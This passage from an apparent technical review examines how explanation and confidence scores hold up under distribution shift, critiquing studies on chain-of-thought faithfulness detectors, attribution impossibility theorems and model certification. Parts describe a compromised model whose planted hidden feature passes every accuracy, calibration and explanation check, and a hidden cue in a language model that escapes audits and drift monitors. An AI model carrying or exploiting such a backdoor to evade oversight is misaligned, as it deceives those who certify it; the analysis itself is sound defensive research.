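The consistency score beat the network's margin (the gap between its two highest class scores) by 0.05 to 0.11 on images with added noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images. Testing only on noise, as many studies of explanation scores do, would have led to the wrong conclusion that the consistency score is better in general.

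Another weakness appeared under a less artificial shift. In a set of retinal scans, drusen (deposits under the retina) make up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others. Adding noise to the input would not have revealed these errors, because the mix of diseases had changed but the images were no harder to read.

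#### Separate sampling noise from shift

A verdict that changes between the familiar and shifted versions of a case might also have changed on a rerun, so the shift may not be responsible. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tried to separate the effect of shift from this run-to-run variation for detectors that judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. They changed the reasoning in ways that should not affect its faithfulness, such as paraphrasing or translating it, and counted how often the detector's verdict flipped. They also trained each detector from four random seeds and measured how often the verdicts differed between seeds without any shift. They attribute the difference between the two rates to shift.

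| Detector | Verdicts that flip | Due to random seed | Due to shift | Seed's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution consistency | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.050 | 82% |
| Mentions of a planted hint | 0.310 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 30% |
| Edits to the reasoning | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.196 | 30% |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 30% |
| Mixed features of each case | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 30% |
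| SIFT (their own) | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 27% |

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the instability "across all detectors" is random. Their figures support this only for attribution consistency. For the other five detectors, shift accounts for about 70% or more of the instability. The seed also accounts for exactly 30% of the instability in four detectors, a surprising coincidence if the researchers measured each one separately.

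Subtracting the seed rate from the total also assumes that retraining noise contributes to the flips. It can do so only if the two verdicts come from separately trained detectors, but the study's definition applies the same detector to both versions. And if both causes were present and independent, some flips would cancel out. With a seed rate a and a shift rate b, the verdicts would differ with probability a + b − 2ab. A total of 0.282 with a = 0.232 then gives b = 0.093, nearly twice the 0.050 that subtraction gives.

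The study's AUROC figures also suggest that shift matters more than its conclusion implies. The detector based on edits to the reasoning had the highest AUROC on familiar data, 0.85, but one of the lowest on reasoning in another language, 0.57. That drop is about twenty times the detector's standard deviation across seeds, 0.013. SIFT had the lowest AUROC on familiar data, 0.75, but the highest in the other language, 0.65, so choosing the detector with the best results on familiar data would have been a poor choice for this shift.

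A rerun baseline is still the right idea, and it applies directly to LIME and other explainers that use randomly perturbed copies of an input. An evaluator can explain each familiar input twice with different copies, do the same for the shifted inputs, and count only the additional disagreement on the shifted inputs as an effect of the shift.

The study's 14,996 chains of thought come from only 750 questions, so it computes confidence intervals with the questions as the independent cases. Similarly, a test that perturbs each of 500 inputs at ten noise levels produces 5,000 results but has only 500 independent cases.

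#### Compare with simple baselines

Explanation scores should be compared at the same rate of deferral, because a method that defers more will usually look more accurate. SIFT, for example, gives no verdict on 51% of cases, which makes the remaining ones easier. When Mohammad and colleagues had SIFT and a plain ensemble each judge 70% of cases, their combined scores were 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

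The network's own confidence is the most important baseline, since it takes no extra computation. On clean images, the consistency score of Kalita and Singh detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819 on their main set of networks, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, although it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. They also prove why the two overlap. If a change to the image moves the class scores by a vector Δ, the label can flip only when:

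margin ≤ √2·‖Δ‖

The clean output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if wrong predictions move more than right ones with the same clean output. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Consistency is more useful when something has corrupted the confidence itself. When an attack altered images to make the network confidently wrong, consistency separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence.

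An explanation score can be tested the same way, by checking whether it still predicts bad explanations among inputs on which the model is similarly confident. Stability may partly measure the same thing as the margin, as label consistency did.

Scores that rate a whole model or explainer should also be compared with a clean-accuracy baseline. Across 13 networks, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on corrupted ones with a rank correlation of 0.99, and the consistency score added almost nothing once Kalita and Singh accounted for clean accuracy. Consistency had a correlation of 0.19 with how much better or worse a network did under shift than its clean accuracy suggested, after they removed one badly calibrated network and redid the fit on a different scale. Before those changes the correlation was 0.79, and that one network produced most of it.

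## What has been proved about the limits

Even a careful test covers only a few of the shifts that might occur when a score is used. A proof can cover a whole family of shifts or networks, but only under its assumptions, and researchers sometimes conclude more than their theorems prove.

### How large a shift exposes an error

An explanation that is simpler than the network must differ from it on some inputs. If those inputs are rare in the training data, the average error is small, but a shift that makes them common increases it. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) calculates how large such a shift has to be.

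The theorem treats the explanation as a model that makes its own predictions and compares it with a reference model. It assumes that:

- on the training distribution, the average losses of the two models differ by at most ε₀
- in some region A of the inputs, the explanation's loss exceeds the reference model's by at least δ on average.

Now draw a share λ of the inputs from region A and the rest from the training distribution. The new gap between the two losses is a weighted average of the old ones, which gives the proof in one line:

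new gap = (1 − λ)·(gap on training distribution) + λ·(gap in A) ≥ −(1 − λ)·ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀

Setting λ = (Δ + ε₀)/δ is enough to make the gap at least Δ. Suppose the two losses differ by at most ε₀ = 0.01 in training, the explanation is worse by δ = 0.2 in region A, and the target gap is Δ = 0.05. Then λ = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. The size of the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. This distance is at most λ, so a shift of size 0.3 or less can produce the target gap.

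Li calls such a shift modest, but 0.3 is quite large. If the explanation is never better than the reference model outside region A, then A can hold at most 5% of the training distribution, because 5% of 0.2 is already 0.01. The shift would raise the share of a region with 5% of the inputs to 0.7·5% + 30%, or 33.5%. Such an increase in rare cases could happen at a specialist hospital but would be unusual elsewhere.

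Li's losses compare each model with the true labels. For a post-hoc explanation, one can use the network's own outputs as the labels instead. The network's loss is then always zero, so the gap is the explanation's infidelity. Because this gap can't be negative, the bound improves to λδ, and a shift of 0.25 is enough in the example. With true labels, the shift can also change the reference model's own loss, by up to λ times the largest possible loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, that is up to 0.3, six times the gap in the example. So the theorem does not support Li's summary that the shift leaves the reference model unchanged.

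The theorem also requires a region where the explanation is clearly wrong. An explanation that differs from the network by a tiny amount everywhere is still a simplification, but no shift can make its error large. The theorem shows only that a harmful shift exists, so the next shift may not be harmful. A shift away from region A, for example, would make the explanation look better.

Li proposes combining many explanations. But the combination is also a simplification, so the theorem still applies if the combination is wrong in some region. Combining helps only if the individual explanations make different mistakes. Deferral is another option, because the theorem assumes that people use the explanation on every input. A confidence score that identified the inputs in region A would let people defer on them, which would remove the problem however common those inputs became.

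An earlier theorem places no limit on the size of the shift. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that an explanation fitted to one neighbourhood always fails in some other neighbourhood, unless the network is as simple as the explanation. For example, suppose a straight line is used to explain the function |x| between −1 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ at −1, 0 and 1. Every line is therefore wrong by at least ½ somewhere, and fails in a neighbourhood around that point. The line y = x is exact for positive inputs but wrong by 2 at x = −1. Han and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best explanation without first choosing the neighbourhood it should cover.

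### New data from the same distribution

The results are more encouraging without a shift. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied explainers such as MAPLE, which fit a linear model to real examples near the input. MAPLE reuses one finite dataset for every explanation, so it could overfit that data, whereas LIME can generate as many altered copies of the input as it needs.

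To measure the error, they take an input x and a random point x′ near it, and use the explanation fitted at x′ to predict the network's output at x. They average the squared error over many such pairs. With high probability, and up to a constant factor:

error on new inputs ≤ error on the fitting data + ρ · R · ln m

Here m is the number of examples, and R measures the complexity of the linear models and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of different examples overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if they are completely separate.

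With m = 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, R is about 0.01. The extra error is then about 0.01 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and 1 if they are separate, which guarantees nothing for outputs between 0 and 1. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) gives the intuition that a tiny neighbourhood contains very few examples, so an explanation can fit those well and still miss the next one. In its experiments on several small tabular datasets, there were neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only as m to the power 0.2, without a sharp rise in the fitting error. For 10,000 examples, ρ is then about 6 and the extra error about 0.06.

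The guarantee covers the average over all inputs, so a particular explanation can still be poor. It also requires the network to be trained on separate data. For images, the neighbourhoods used in practice hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial.

If the error at any input lies between 0 and B, a distribution shift can raise the average error by at most B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. With B = 1 and a distance of 0.1, an average error of 0.05 can rise to at most 0.15. An average fidelity measured at one hospital is therefore still informative at another, as long as the two distributions differ little and someone can bound the difference. For X-rays, though, this distance is very hard to measure because it depends on every combination of pixels.

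### What an attribution reveals about the network

Even an exact attribution may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions that are complete and linear, as those from SHAP and integrated gradients are. Complete attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

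Two networks each take one input x, and both are explained at x = 2 against a baseline of 0. The first computes x/2. The second network's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 1.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for each. But raising x slightly above 2 increases the first network's output and decreases the second's.

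The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether raising a feature raises the output. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all networks whose output rises, and b the same for those whose output falls. Then:

a + b ≤ 1

No rule has a better guarantee than tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, the proof constructs a network that has both. This requires a class of networks that can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can, and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input. The same result holds for deciding whether the network is sensitive to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

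The worst case over all possible networks may not resemble the networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They compared the attributions with the measured effect of changing each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

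This limits what a confidence score for a Shapley value can achieve. In the example with one input, both networks have an attribution of exactly 1, so a zero-width interval at 1 has perfect coverage for both, but the user still can't tell whether raising x would help. A conformal interval has the same limit, because its guarantee covers the Shapley value, not what the user infers from it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down which function the network could be. They take all the candidate functions that give the same prediction at the input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

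Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and that SHAP values are uninformative for the class of all decision trees. Gradients are informative for linear functions, because the prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole function. This no longer holds if the network may deviate slightly from a straight line. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so its gradient at one point indicates almost nothing about its overall behaviour.

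They also prove that explanations become informative if the function is simple enough, for example if its gradients and curvature are small, or if it is a shallow decision tree. Explanations can also become informative if they come with a guarantee that they hold throughout a neighbourhood. The certificates described earlier could provide this, but a certificate based on random samples is only an estimate, and the theorem assumes a guarantee. This is the clearest theoretical case for attaching extra information to an explanation, because a guaranteed range can make an otherwise uninformative explanation informative.

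### Identical checks, different networks

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can agree on every check of accuracy, calibration and coverage and still rely on different features. Although explanations are hard to verify, checking the predictions thoroughly is therefore not enough to show that the explanations can be trusted.

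The proof uses a feature v that is always 0 in the certification data, the data used to check the model. Suppose a reliable model answers "yes" when x₁ is positive, and a compromised model answers "yes" when x₁ − 8v is positive. As long as v is 0, the two models compute the same score, so any number calculated from the inputs, labels and outputs, such as accuracy, calibration error or conformal coverage, must also be the same for both, however much data there is.

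In use, v may become 1. Suppose this happens for 40% of the inputs, independently of the right answer, and that half of the right answers are "yes". The compromised model then answers "no" to almost all of those inputs and gets half of them right. If the reliable model is right 90% of the time, the compromised model's accuracy is 0.6·90% + 0.4·50% = 74%.

Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with a planted weight of 8. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824 and a coverage of 0.882 on the certification data, but the compromised model's accuracy fell to 0.409 when the researchers activated the hidden feature. They also showed that v can vary slightly. With a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the difference in coverage stayed below 0.005.

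A hidden feature can also arise without an attacker. In many sets of digit images, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A network trained without any penalty on large weights keeps its random starting weights for those pixels, because the update to each weight is proportional to the pixel's value. Two training runs can therefore produce networks that agree on all ordinary digits but disagree when the corners contain a scanning artefact.

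In the paper, "fidelity" means how closely a model's sensitivity to each feature matches that of a reference model, which is different from faithfulness. The compromised model's gradient, (1, −8), is a perfectly faithful explanation of that model, and it scores badly only because the reliable model's gradient is (1, 0). The score shows whether the two models rely on the same features, so it can be high even if those features are the wrong ones.

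### Can a black-box explainer find the difference?

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding the hidden feature requires access to the model's weights, gradients or internal activations. They add that, under the theorem's constraints on information, nobody can rule out this kind of failure in advance for a model available only through a vendor's interface.

The theorem covers only checks that use outputs on inputs drawn from the certification data, so it does not apply to someone who can choose the inputs. In the example, changing v from 0 to 1 on an ordinary input with x₁ = 1 lowers the compromised model's score from 1 to −7 and changes its answer from "yes" to "no". This test does not require access to the weights, and two queries with slightly different values of v also give the gradient with respect to v.

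Whether a black-box explainer finds the feature depends on how it makes its copies. The comparison of eight explainers by Han and colleagues helps to show which ones would:

| Explainer | How it changes the input | Changes a feature that is 0? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Multiplies each feature by 0 or 1 | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Multiplies the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | No |
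| C-LIME, SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to each feature | Yes |

The explainers that multiply give v an attribution of 0 for both models. Explainers that fill in missing features with values from the data also give 0, because v is always 0 in the data. For a linear model, the exact Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which for v is −8·(0 − 0) = 0. Any confidence score computed only from such explanations, or from the copies used to produce them, is therefore also the same for both models. A conformal interval could have perfect coverage for both.

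Only unrealistic copies can provide evidence here, because every realistic input has v = 0, although earlier sections identified such copies as a source of error. An explainer that replaces hidden features with realistic content, or gives unrealistic copies less weight, is therefore more likely to miss the feature than one that adds noise. Unrealistic copies show how the model extrapolates, which matters only if v might change in use.

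Choosing which inputs to query is practical only for simple hidden features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated black-box queries can determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. In their example, with ten features that may matter only in combination, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model at least 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so at the same rate 20 features would take about 200 million.

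Structural access is not always enough either. In an experiment with a language model, neither the coverage check nor an audit of explanations revealed a hidden cue. The audit used gradients from inside the model, but only on inputs without the cue.

The theorem also does not rule out monitoring inputs after release. Since v was never 1 in the certification data, checking each feature against its range in that data would flag the first input with v = 1. This check requires no labels, explanations or access to the model, but it would miss a hidden combination of features that are each within their usual range.

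### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose checking predictions and explanations together. The competence envelope is the operating conditions, such as the amount of training data and the degree of drift, under which both checks pass. The prediction check requires conformal coverage of at least 0.88, against a target of 0.90, and the explanation check requires explanation drift of at most 0.20. Explanation drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's overall attribution profile and a reference profile, so it is 0 when the two profiles have the same proportions.

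Their main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on the war in Ukraine. A linear classifier predicted from the text whether users would forward a message often. The researchers trained it on messages from January 2026 and tested it on each month up to May. The table shows the results with 2,400 training messages.

| Test month | Coverage | Accuracy | Explanation drift |
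|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.933 | 0.835 | 0.18 |
| February | 0.890 | 0.752 | 0.18 |
| March | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.18 |
| April | 0.839 | 0.682 | 0.18 |
| May | 0.815 | 0.652 | 0.18 |

They also varied the number of training messages. These are the results for January:

| Training messages | Coverage | Accuracy | Explanation drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.13 |
| 2,400 | 0.933 | 0.835 | 0.18 |
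| 1,200 | 0.926 | 0.791 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 0.917 | 0.761 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 0.906 | 0.724 | 0.33 |

The researchers conclude that coverage is sensitive to the passage of time and explanation drift to a shortage of data, so each check detects a failure that the other misses. The coverage result is evidence that a conformal guarantee weakens as data change. Weighting the calibration data might have restored some of the lost coverage, but only if the relationship between a message's text and its popularity had stayed the same.

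The fall from 0.93 to 0.82 probably overstates the effect. Conformal coverage on familiar data should be close to 0.90 regardless of the number of training messages, but in January it was higher, and it rose to 0.953 with more training messages. This would happen if some January test messages were also training messages, since a model is usually more accurate on examples it has already seen. Without that overlap, the fall would be from about 0.90 to 0.82, which is still substantial.

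The study's method guarantees its finding that explanation drift hardly changes over time. The attribution profile comes from the classifier's weights, and the researchers trained each classifier once, on January data. Testing a classifier on later messages does not change its weights, so at each training size the drift is identical in all five months, to every reported decimal. It would have been identical even if the explanations of individual messages had become useless. The drift is also the same in every test year for their second dataset, 36,642 Reddit posts about climate change from 2017 to 2023.

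A fairer test would compute the average size of each feature's attribution on each month's messages. This average can change even if the weights do not. One could also retrain the classifier every month and compare the weights. The published figures do not show how explanations respond to distribution shift.

When the amount of data changes, explanation drift measures how much the learned weights depend on the training sample, which is similar to what the spread across an ensemble measures. The check on predictions also detected the shortage of data, because accuracy in January fell from 0.867 to 0.724. Only coverage did not reveal it, as expected of a conformal method.

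The limit of 0.20 is also too loose for the failure that motivates the theorem. In another experiment, as a hidden cue gained influence over the text classifier, the share of targeted messages it caused to be misclassified rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed near 0.90, and explanation drift rose from 0.098 to 0.177 but never reached the limit, so the joint check would have approved every one of these models. A limit strict enough to reject any of them would also have rejected the ordinary classifier with 2,400 training messages, which had a drift of 0.18.

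The researchers also built a monitor that needs no labels, to warn users when a model leaves its envelope. They describe it as combining input drift, explanation stability and prediction uncertainty, but the figures they report for it are average uncertainty alone. On Telegram, average uncertainty rose from 0.212 in January to 0.247 in March, while the error rate rose from 13% to 28%. By May the error rate had reached 35%, but average uncertainty had fallen to 0.242, so a user who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped getting worse.
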